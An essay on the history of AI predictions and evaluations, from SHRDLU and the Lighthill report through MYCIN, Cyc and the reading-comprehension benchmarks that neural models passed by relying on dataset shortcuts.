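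Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. The article is certainly careless in places. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggests that the robot of the title, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth. But Minsky was an optimist in any case. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, recalled Minsky's claim that AI research would solve the problem within a generation. Under the colleagues' more cautious forecast of fifteen years, the machine would have arrived by 1985.

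Darrach was writing about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that rolled from room to room, pushed blocks around and handled about 100 words of English, so this forecast did not come from fluent text. He reported that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language. The timetable proved a worse guide to the following decades than a remark by Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, who told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to make a machine see that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch.

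According to Dreyfus, SHRDLU gave researchers hope that they could reach human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) preferred the blocks world and children's stories to the games and puzzles of earlier research. Discussing a program that solved analogy problems from intelligence tests, they argued that with the right mechanisms for handling descriptions, one could easily solve harder visual problems and adapt the mechanisms to language and learning. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, addressed to the Pentagon's research agency, listed story understanding and more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU among its projects.

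### Why larger worlds did not follow

Someone had to write every meaning by hand, and the meanings of common words were long. In "a big red block and a little one", "a little one" means a little red block, not a little big red block, so the procedure for "one" needed a rule about which adjectives to carry over. "Pick up" meant grasping and lifting when applied to one block, but putting things away when applied to "all of your toys". The IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd* calls the program a classic example of how hard it is to give a computer knowledge of meaning this way. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, held that intelligence depends more on large amounts of diverse knowledge than on a few general principles, which would mean that programmers could not avoid this work by finding better principles.

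The blocks world was also closed, meaning the model held every relevant fact. Ben-Avi explains that SHRDLU's reasoning could not distinguish a false statement from one whose truth was unknown. This caused few problems in the blocks world, where any block not listed as being in the box was in fact somewhere else. A program that reasoned the same way about a town would conclude that any shop missing from its records did not exist.

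Winograd gave an example of what an open world demands. "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke" leaves it unclear whether the bottle or the table broke. If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, it was the table, since no tool will mend a bottle. If he has asked for the furniture polish, it was the bottle, since nobody polishes a broken table. SHRDLU chose what "it" referred to mainly by grammar and recent mention, and he admitted that such rules touched only the tiniest part of the knowledge required. (Hector Levesque later built a test, the Winograd schema challenge, from sentences with this sort of ambiguity.)

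The pieces of knowledge also affected one another. In a program built from procedures, the programmer decides in advance which procedure calls which. That makes the program fast, but a change to one procedure can break others that rely on it. Most pairs of procedures never interact, but a programmer has to find out which ones do, and there are 1,225 pairs among 50 procedures and 124,750 among 500.

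The alternative was to store each fact separately and let a general method of logical proof combine them. Adding a fact was then easy, but using it was not. Winograd told his audience that doubling the number of facts in such a system squared its running time:

T(2n) = T(n)²

where T(n) is the time needed with n facts. This is exponential growth. If a proof takes 1,000 steps with 50 facts, it takes a million with 100 and a trillion with 200. Systems of this kind usually held fewer than a hundred facts. Winograd's procedures avoided much of that search, at the price of the interactions between them.

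The dialogue made SHRDLU look more robust than it was. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through it line by line. He said the program would probably answer a new question that closely resembled one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it fit for strangers to use. Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, reports that the surviving source code reproduces only part of the dialogue, and that a demonstration program which still runs is a replay of recorded exchanges. He also cites Winograd's recollection that researchers in those days built impressive but fragile demonstrations, believing they could make them robust later, which proved much harder than anyone expected. A dialogue that the builder chose and debugged shows what a program can do at its best, but it can't be used to estimate how often the program would fail for other users.

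### Dreyfus's objection and Winograd's change of mind

In the late 1970s Hubert Dreyfus argued that adding more microworlds would never produce the human world. In his view, the worlds of business and the theatre are not self-contained parts that add up to everyday life. Someone who follows a business deal already knows what people want, what a promise is and why anyone would lie. On this view the blocks world was easy because Winograd had removed everything that makes ordinary understanding possible, so success there was not evidence of progress outside it.

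Dreyfus's objection to joining microworlds together explains well why SHRDLU had no successor that covered a kitchen or a shop, but it applies to programs that acquire their knowledge one area at a time. A language model learns from text on many subjects at once, so it may pick up much of the shared background Dreyfus had in mind without anyone writing it down. His argument does not settle whether this can work.

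Conversations with Dreyfus and work with the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores helped turn Winograd away from AI. He and Flores published a critique of the field in 1986. The IT History Society records his later view that communication succeeds through the real intelligence of the listener. Because computers at the time lacked that intelligence, he thought people would do better with other ways of communicating with them, and he moved into designing software for human users. His verdict on SHRDLU's method carries some weight because he had created the program and had reason to defend it.

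### The Lighthill report

By then the British government's Science Research Council had commissioned James Lighthill, a Cambridge authority on fluid dynamics, to give an outside opinion of the whole field. He presented his 1973 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into advanced automation, research on the brain, and a bridge between them that consisted largely of building robots. He approved of the first two and thought the bridge had failed.

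His main argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the kind of exponential growth that Winograd described in his lectures. He argued that any attempt to extend SHRDLU's methods to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

The council published the survey and several responses to it in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). One response came from Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had much to lose. Michie also debated Lighthill on BBC television, where he pointed to Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that assembled toys from a heap of parts. Freddy was evidence against the charge that robot research had achieved nothing, but it worked in its own microworld and so had little bearing on whether such methods would extend beyond it.

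John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, replied to Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a brain or a machine. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had put much of their effort into avoiding it. But he conceded that too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time without identifying the mechanism that made it possible, a criticism that also applies to SHRDLU's admirers.

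British funding for AI fell sharply after Lighthill's report. Lighthill was right that SHRDLU's methods would not extend beyond the blocks world, as optimists had expected them to. His argument concerned programs that search through possibilities using rules and facts supplied by hand, so it did not prove that machines could never discuss a wide range of subjects.

### Was the optimism reasonable?

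The optimism about SHRDLU was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Researchers at MIT could read the program's code, so they were not misled the way ELIZA's users were. They knew SHRDLU was fairly simple and concluded that understanding might be simpler than people had feared. Within a few years, they had seen programs progress from spotting the word "mother" to building a steeple from a definition. The strongest evidence that the approach would stall came later, from attempts to extend it. If those attempts had succeeded, historians would now describe SHRDLU as an early program that understood language.

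This is a fair defence of the decision to pursue the method, but a weaker defence of the dates. By 1970 one approach to language had already worked on samples and then stalled. According to Winograd, the first translation programs relied on a dictionary and rules of grammar, and failed because they had no knowledge of the world. They could not distinguish the buyer in "the fish was bought by the cook" from the place in "the fish was bought by the river". An official American report had said in the mid-1960s that those techniques would not succeed.

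A talented programmer needed about two years to write SHRDLU, which covered one table of blocks. Before predicting general intelligence in eight or fifteen years, forecasters could have asked how long a second microworld would take and how much of SHRDLU it could reuse.

### The dialogue again, with language models

In December 2025 Hesse tested three language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family on Winograd's dialogue. Each model received the state of the table as structured text and could give the arm the same commands SHRDLU could: move, grasp and let go. Hesse awarded up to 41 points for correct responses. For comparison, he also scored the recorded demonstration and a modern translation of the surviving code.

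| System | Points out of 41 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstration | 40 | unknown | unknown |
| GPT-5 Pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 h 26 min |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 h 14 min |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 min |
| Translated SHRDLU code | 13 | about zero | about zero |

The 40 points come from a recording, so they don't measure how the original program would do today. The 13 points for the translated code are not a fair measure either, since Hesse suspects the code came from a faulty version of the source. GPT-5 Pro's score is more informative because the model handled nearly the whole dialogue, though slowly and at considerable expense, without anyone having written procedures for blocks into it.

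It is weak evidence beyond that. Hesse ran each system once and called his scoring "a bit ad-hoc". Some questions make sense only if the system has carried out earlier commands correctly, so one mistake can lower the score by several points. Even if the questions were independent, the gap between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would be only about two standard errors. The dialogue has also been in print since the early 1970s, so it was very probably in the models' training data. Hesse used the original wording throughout, so his test doesn't show how well the models would do with reworded commands or a different set of blocks.

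## Expert systems and Cyc: brittleness gets its name, 1975 to 1995

SHRDLU dealt with imaginary blocks, but other researchers in the 1970s chose real subjects that were nearly as narrow and wrote down what specialists knew about them. Their programs, called expert systems, applied this knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to cases in one field. The best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections.

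### A consultation with MYCIN

One of MYCIN's rules, put into English, ran roughly like this:

```
IF    the infection is primary bacteremia, and
      the culture came from a normally sterile site, and
      the bacteria probably entered through the gut
THEN  there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that
      the organism is Bacteroides
```

Primary bacteremia means bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Specialists supplied these numbers from their own judgement, so they were not probabilities. If two rules supported the same organism with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

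x + y(1 − x)

so that 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. If a condition was itself uncertain, the program multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the weakest condition.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it gathered all the rules that could identify one and checked their conditions. When it could not establish a condition from other rules, it asked the doctor. The dialogue was in English, but *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) pointed out that only the program wrote sentences. The doctor typed single words or standard phrases, so MYCIN never had to interpret free text.

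The doctor could also ask for reasons, much as SHRDLU's user could. If she typed "WHY" in response to a question about how the bacteria had entered, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply and listed the conditions already met. Typing "HOW" produced the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations accurately described the program's reasoning but did not justify the rules themselves. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, later discussed a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The rule exists because the drug damages growing teeth and bones, but the program did not contain that reason, so it could not work out that a doctor might break the rule to save a child's life.

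In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded evaluation of MYCIN. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten patients with meningitis: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and plans by five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the plans without knowing who had written them, or that one author was a program. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%.

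MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, far too small to show that it was better. The result supports the claim that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists when both worked from written cases. However, every patient had meningitis, so the study could not show how MYCIN would perform on a disease it did not cover.

### The cholera patient

In McCarthy's example, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from cholera long before the two weeks were up. A human specialist as good as MYCIN at choosing antibiotics would know this. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death.

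McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limitations. The second part of this definition goes beyond the usual idea of brittleness as a drop in performance. A program that stopped and reported that cholera was outside its field would still be narrow, but much less dangerous.

MYCIN did reject names that were not in its vocabulary. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user entered the new bacterium, the program replied "unrecognized response". Cholera passed this check because the name of its bacterium was in the vocabulary. The certainty factors gave no warning either, because they measured how strongly the evidence supported one of the program's own conclusions, and no rule tested whether the case fell within the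 program's scope.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explained why builders overlook this. They imagined an expert entering a rule for a medical system: if a doctor asks a patient "do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has x. Anybody reading the rule knows what doctors, patients and interviews are, and so knows that a patient might lie about a family history of insanity. The program has none of this knowledge. For the program, the rule might as well be:

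```
If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D,
Then conclude F002(B,C).
```

Lenat and colleagues called the mistake a "knowledge illusion". It is McDermott's wishful mnemonic again, now in every term of a medical rule.

McCarthy's example should be read with some caution, because it is a single case from a researcher who had been arguing for common sense in programs since 1958, and MYCIN's builders never offered the program as a cholera adviser. He granted that a physician would presumably see that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, and that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood the program's limits. The specialists he consulted disagreed about releasing MYCIN, which never went into routine use. Some would have been content if somebody kept its medical knowledge up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it contained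 no knowledge of its own limitations.

### Springtime and a warning

Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders and work out which parts each computer needed. In 1989 the company estimated that its configuration programs saved it more than $40 million a year. The work suited an expert system because Digital decided which parts existed, so the subject had clear limits. Even so, staff had to keep rewriting rules as the products changed.

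The forecasts went well beyond systems for ordering parts. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Its planners hoped for machines that could converse in ordinary language and a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned American readers in 1983 that knowledge was becoming the new wealth of nations and that Japan might take the lead. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert-system technology. The US Department of Defense responded to the Japanese project with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country.

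At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott asked his colleagues to imagine a bad outcome for AI. In the scenario, which Mitchell quotes, self-driving vehicles "fail to roll" within five years, every start-up fails, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He called this an "AI winter". He meant it as a warning and gave no probability, so it does not strictly count as a successful forecast, but Mitchell notes that a winter arrived about five years later. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. In her account, the Japanese and American programmes ran into the same brittleness as the expert systems. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. It had built fast parallel computers for logic, but not machines that could hold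 a conversation.

### Cyc: a cure for brittleness

Computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought brittleness could be fixed. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) reports that American companies, afraid of losing the computer market to Japan, set up a research consortium in Texas with money for long projects. Lenat left Stanford to join it in 1984 and build Cyc, a store of the everyday knowledge that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have.

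He and his co-authors observed that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails. They described how Cyc would do the same with the interview rule. Its builders would tell it that a medical interview is a kind of questioning, and that questioning is a kind of communication. They would already have entered the conditions for successful communication, such as that the listener understands and that the speaker wants to convey the message. Cyc could then negate each condition to produce exceptions the doctor had never typed: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to give the true answer, or remembered wrongly.

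This answers the knowledge illusion, because it connects F083 to other things the program can reason about. But it works only where somebody has entered the right conditions, so the forecast depended on how many facts common sense contains. Lenat and colleagues planned to encode about 400 very different encyclopedia articles themselves, along with the knowledge needed to understand them. A larger staff would then add about 30,000 more, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. They estimated that all of this would take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph a day per person.

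The Cyc team's plan assumed that new articles would soon need few new common-sense entries because earlier entries would cover most of what they required. In late 1985 each new article still required dozens. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need only 3,000 further entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article. The team wrote in advance that a failure to level off would be an interesting finding about common sense.

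The Cyc team entered the knowledge by hand because AI programs of the time could extract almost nothing from raw text. But they expected learning to become easier as the program knew more, and suggested that it might eventually "read" some of the remaining articles on its own. The longer plan had three stages of about ten years each: building the store of knowledge, then understanding language, then making discoveries. Counting from 1984, Cyc would have moved on to language in the mid-1990s. In a 1990 book with Ramanathan Guha, Lenat predicted a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early years of the next century. The philosopher Jack Copeland notes in his essay *CYC* that Lenat and Guha, in the same book, gave the project no more than a 50 to 60% chance of success.

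### Pratt's questions

*Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) reported that Cyc held about 400,000 assertions by the mid-1990s and described Cyc's purpose as breaking the brittleness bottleneck "once and for all". In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the Cyc project with a list of questions. He first saw demonstrations, including one that searched for pictures by their captions. Asked for "someone relaxing", it found a picture of three men in beachwear holding surfboards, though the caption did not contain the word "relaxing".

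Pratt's own questions went less well. Hal Finney (2001), summarizing Pratt's report on a mailing list, wrote that Cyc had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and the fact that the earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. It classed bread as food but could not determine that bread is not a drink. Pratt barely used his prepared list because most of the questions were clearly too hard.

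One result from Cyc shows that a large store of facts can still be brittle. Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc "doesn't know that you die without food". Yet by Finney's account, it contained the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation. It had no connection between hunger and starvation, so it could not get from the first fact to the second. A person who learns the two words connects them without being told to, but in Cyc somebody had to enter the connection.

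Copeland found a similar weakness in the way Cyc represented causes. It recorded "X causes Y" by attaching the label "causal" to the logical statement "if X then Y". In standard logic, that statement is true whenever Y is true, whether or not X is. Suppose Freddie's fork squashes a french fry. Then "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry squashes" is true even though Dan's foot never moved. Because a foot can squash a fry, nothing in the representation prevents the program from labelling the statement "causal" and concluding that Dan's foot squashed this one. Copeland complained that the label had no meaning behind it, and Lenat and colleagues had said nearly the same about the terms in expert systems.

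### Too early, or the wrong test?

Cyc's supporters had grounds for objecting to Pratt's test, which was one short session with no agreed scoring. They could also point out that the program had about three times as many assertions by 2002, and that it had taken part in a 1998 Pentagon exercise in which teams entered 300 pages of specialized information into their systems and then answered complicated questions about it. The company claimed that Cyc outscored all the other systems combined. Finney thought the two results were compatible, because Cyc was good at combining facts that people had prepared for it, which was what the Pentagon tested, and Pratt had asked about things that nobody had prepared. Finney doubted that tripling the assertions would have changed Pratt's verdict much, and he found no later invitation to an outsider to repeat the test.

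By 2002, Cyc had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work and was still far from finished. The comparison with the original 150 person-years is rough, because that figure covered only the staff who would enter the encyclopedia. A research version later held about five million facts, but no published measurement shows whether the need for new common-sense entries ever levelled off. No version of Cyc reached the predicted human-level breadth of knowledge or began to learn mainly by reading on its own.

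Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, reported that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that few people outside the company used it. He also noted that customers had kept paying for 30 years, so they were presumably satisfied. In his view, outsiders could not judge the project properly. Almost everything in Cyc was probably true, because people had written it by hand, but the important measure was how much of common sense it covered, and nobody had a representative sample of common sense to check it against.

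Lenat had given the project a 55% chance of success, so its failure is less embarrassing than it looks. He was less cautious about the alternatives. Lenat (1995) compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending "because they advocated violence". As with Winograd's bottle and table, grammar does not determine who "they" are, and Lenat maintained that statistics about words do not either. That was a fair description of the methods available in 1995, which mostly counted words that occurred near each other. Large language models, trained on the statistics of far more text, now routinely resolve such sentences without anyone having entered facts about the police.

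## Reading-comprehension tests that machines passed for the wrong reasons, 2016 to 2020

Cyc's staff entered facts by hand, but by the mid-2010s most language researchers were training neural networks on examples and needed large sets of questions with known answers. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) supplied 107,785 such questions about Wikipedia passages. Less than two years later, two companies announced programs that had beaten the human score, and news outlets reported that machines could read better than people.

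### How SQuAD worked

To build the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), Rajpurkar and colleagues paid online crowdworkers $9 an hour to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight each answer in the text. One paragraph said that precipitation "falls under gravity", and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall. A program had to pick out the words in the paragraph that answered the question, in this case "gravity". It did not have to write a sentence or decide whether the paragraph contained an answer.

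SQuAD used two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a stored answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the program's words that appear in the stored answer, and R is the share of the stored answer's words that the program included. Suppose the stored answer is "monsoon trough" and the program picks "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives it nothing. P is 2/4 and R is 2/2, so F1 gives it 0.67.

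To set the human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least two more workers answer each test question. They treated the second answer to each question as the human attempt and the others as correct. The human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the errors came from highlighting a slightly different phrase. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304% and 91.221% on the same measures for the revised version of the test.

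The human score on SQuAD depended heavily on how it was measured. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used a different method and got an F1 of 80.7%, about ten points below the figure from SQuAD's creators. The best program had reached 84.7% by July 2017, which was above the lower human score but still well below the higher one.

### January 2018

Alibaba announced in January 2018 that its program had scored 82.44% on exact match. The test set contained roughly 10,000 questions, so the program's lead over the human score came to about 14 answers. Microsoft reported 82.65% at almost the same time. People still scored higher than both programs on F1.

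Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language, called the result a "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Microsoft was a little more careful, announcing an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a human". News headlines followed, such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The term "reading comprehension" was a wishful mnemonic here, since the programs had only highlighted phrases slightly more consistently than hurried crowdworkers.

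The forecasts that accompanied the result were modest compared with those of 1970. Alibaba expected its program to help museum visitors and answer some patients' inquiries, and it already used the underlying technology for customer service. Microsoft had a larger ambition, which one of its researchers had described in 2017 as a "literate machine" that could read text, understand it and learn to communicate.

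Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) answered no. The fact-checkers noted that SQuAD's workers had about 24 seconds per answer and earned six cents for each. One worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two gave the parliament building, and the disagreement lowered the human score. The fact-checkers also quoted the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who had told The Verge that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the data, not people's abilities. The programs also made mistakes that a careful reader would not. According to *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), Microsoft's system named the wrong player when asked who had made the most interceptions for a football team, because it had trouble with the word "most".

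Still, progress on the test itself had been fast. Within about four months of SQuAD's release in June 2016, other researchers had closed more than half of the gap between its creators' program and human performance. Rajpurkar and colleagues predicted that the rest would be harder to close. Closing it took about 15 more months, measured by exact-match score.

### The sentence about Jeff Dean

Jia and Liang (2017) had already published strong evidence against the headlines in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They tested sixteen programs after adding one irrelevant sentence to the end of each paragraph. According to one paragraph, quarterback John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading program answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number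 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

A computer drafted these sentences from the questions. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the new sentence could not answer the original question. It then chose a fake answer from a list and combined it with the altered question to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

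The sixteen programs' average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This test was harsh, because Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. Under the same procedure, people fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, largely because only the worst of several attempts counted. In a fairer version, with one sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost about 29 on average, a difference of about 25 points.

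When the four programs studied most closely went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People who went wrong did so only 27.3% of the time, so most of their errors were ordinary slips. The programs apparently picked a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Jia and Liang called this "overstability" because the programs treated sentences with different meanings as if they meant the same thing.

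Researchers tried to fix one program by training it on paragraphs with added sentences. Its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean, it scored only 39.2%. The program seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid certain names. The study did not test the record-holders of January 2018, which came later, but several of its sixteen programs had been among the best of their year.

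### Right answers from half the item

In natural language inference, another popular kind of test, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. For the two main collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three more to pair with it, one for each answer.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple classifier that was given only the second sentence of each pair. Nobody can do the task as intended without the first sentence, but the classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label scores about 35%.

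It succeeded because the workers wrote in predictable ways. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote a false sentence saying that she was *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Many workers made false sentences this way, so negative words became a sign of the label "false". The instructions may have introduced other cues. They gave the example of turning two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of a true sentence.

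To find out how much the workers' habits had helped serious programs, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test into easy items, which their classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three programs scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that difference comes from the selection, since the hard items are those where the workers' habits mislead. The score on the hard items is still about twice what guessing would give, so the program had learned something about how the two sentences were related, though less than one would think from its overall score.

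Performance collapsed more completely on a test of arguments. Each item gave a claim and a reason, and the model had to choose which of two assumptions connected them. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption was that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that all other search engines do. Earlier models had done poorly, and *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded that no program could solve it just by looking at the words.

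Google released the language model BERT in 2018. It was trained on a great deal of text, largely by filling in missing words, and researchers then trained it further for particular tasks. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether BERT could choose which of two assumptions connected a reason to a claim. Its best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Surprised by the result, they hid the claim and the reason, and BERT still reached 71% from the assumptions alone. One cue was the word "not". When only one of the assumptions contained it, that assumption was correct 61% of the time.

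Many words besides "not" also hinted at the right answer, so deleting "not" would not have fixed the test. A new version of the test instead gave every item a twin with the opposite claim, such as "Google is a harmful monopoly", which made the other assumption correct. Each word in the assumptions now appeared in right answers exactly as often as in wrong ones. BERT's best run on the new test scored 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as random guessing.

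Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair conclusion about what BERT learned from this task, which had only 1,210 training examples, but it does not show what BERT could have learned from better examples.

### Catching the rule in use

A score at chance shows that a program has lost the cue it relied on, but doesn't show how it had been using that cue to choose answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started with three rules that a program might be using and built a test called HANS around sentences on which each rule gives the wrong answer.

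| Suspected rule: the first sentence implies... | First sentence | What the rule wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the suspected rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT and the three other programs mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest a consistent error. BERT got every item wrong when one sentence swapped the subject and object of the other, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

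The sentences were difficult for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on them, compared with 92% on ordinary MultiNLI items, though three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were not following the suspected rule, because they did about equally well when it gave the right answer (75%) and when it gave the wrong one (77%).

BERT probably had the grammar it needed, since other research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects. This suggests that it failed to apply grammar it had already learned. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 examples of the same kinds as those in HANS to the training data, and BERT then did very well on HANS. When they left some kinds out of the added examples, BERT handled a number of those kinds correctly but scored 0% on others. The original training data had lacked information about when grammar mattered, and BERT learned this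 only in part from the added examples.

### How a shortcut gets in and stays hidden

In MultiNLI, workers read one sentence and wrote a second. A quick way to write a sentence that followed from the first was to drop a few of its words. Far fewer workers thought of rearranging those words to make a sentence that did not follow. McCoy and colleagues tested the rule that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. They counted 2,158 training items that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right for 89% of them.

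Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors on its examples, regardless of how it reaches the right answers. The shared-words rule removes most of the errors on these items. The 261 exceptions only weakly discourage the rule, and 133 of them had a negative word in the first sentence but not in the second. A network can get those right by learning another shortcut about negative words without giving up the first.

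The usual test cannot reveal a shortcut, because its questions come from the same collection as the training examples. If a shortcut gives the right answer on a share q of the collection, a program that relies on it will score about q on the test. For items with shared words, q is about 89%, which looks like a good grasp of English. Adding more items from the same source only makes the estimate of q more precise. To tell whether a program understands English or relies on the shortcut, researchers need items with a different q. In the half of HANS where the shortcut fails, q is zero, and the programs scored close to zero.

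Removing shortcuts from a finished dataset is difficult. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every false sentence containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. They preferred to balance the cues, as Niven and Kao did with their twins a year later.

### A test designed to require understanding

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed a test meant to prevent shortcuts. He based it on a pair of sentences by Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". Lenat's sentence about the police was a variation on this pair.

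*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out Levesque's conditions for a Winograd schema. The two sentences may differ by only a word or two, and that difference must reverse the answer. Both must read so naturally that people hardly notice the ambiguity. The meanings of the words alone must not determine the answer, which rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. Common word pairings must not determine it either, which also rules out a racing car that was going "fast".

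The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The test used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a rule that ignored the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", would be right half the time.

The test's creators believed that a program that passed would have common sense, and that its builders could go on to create agents capable of tasks thought unique to humans. Others doubted this from the beginning. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the creators, predicting that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could solve the challenge.

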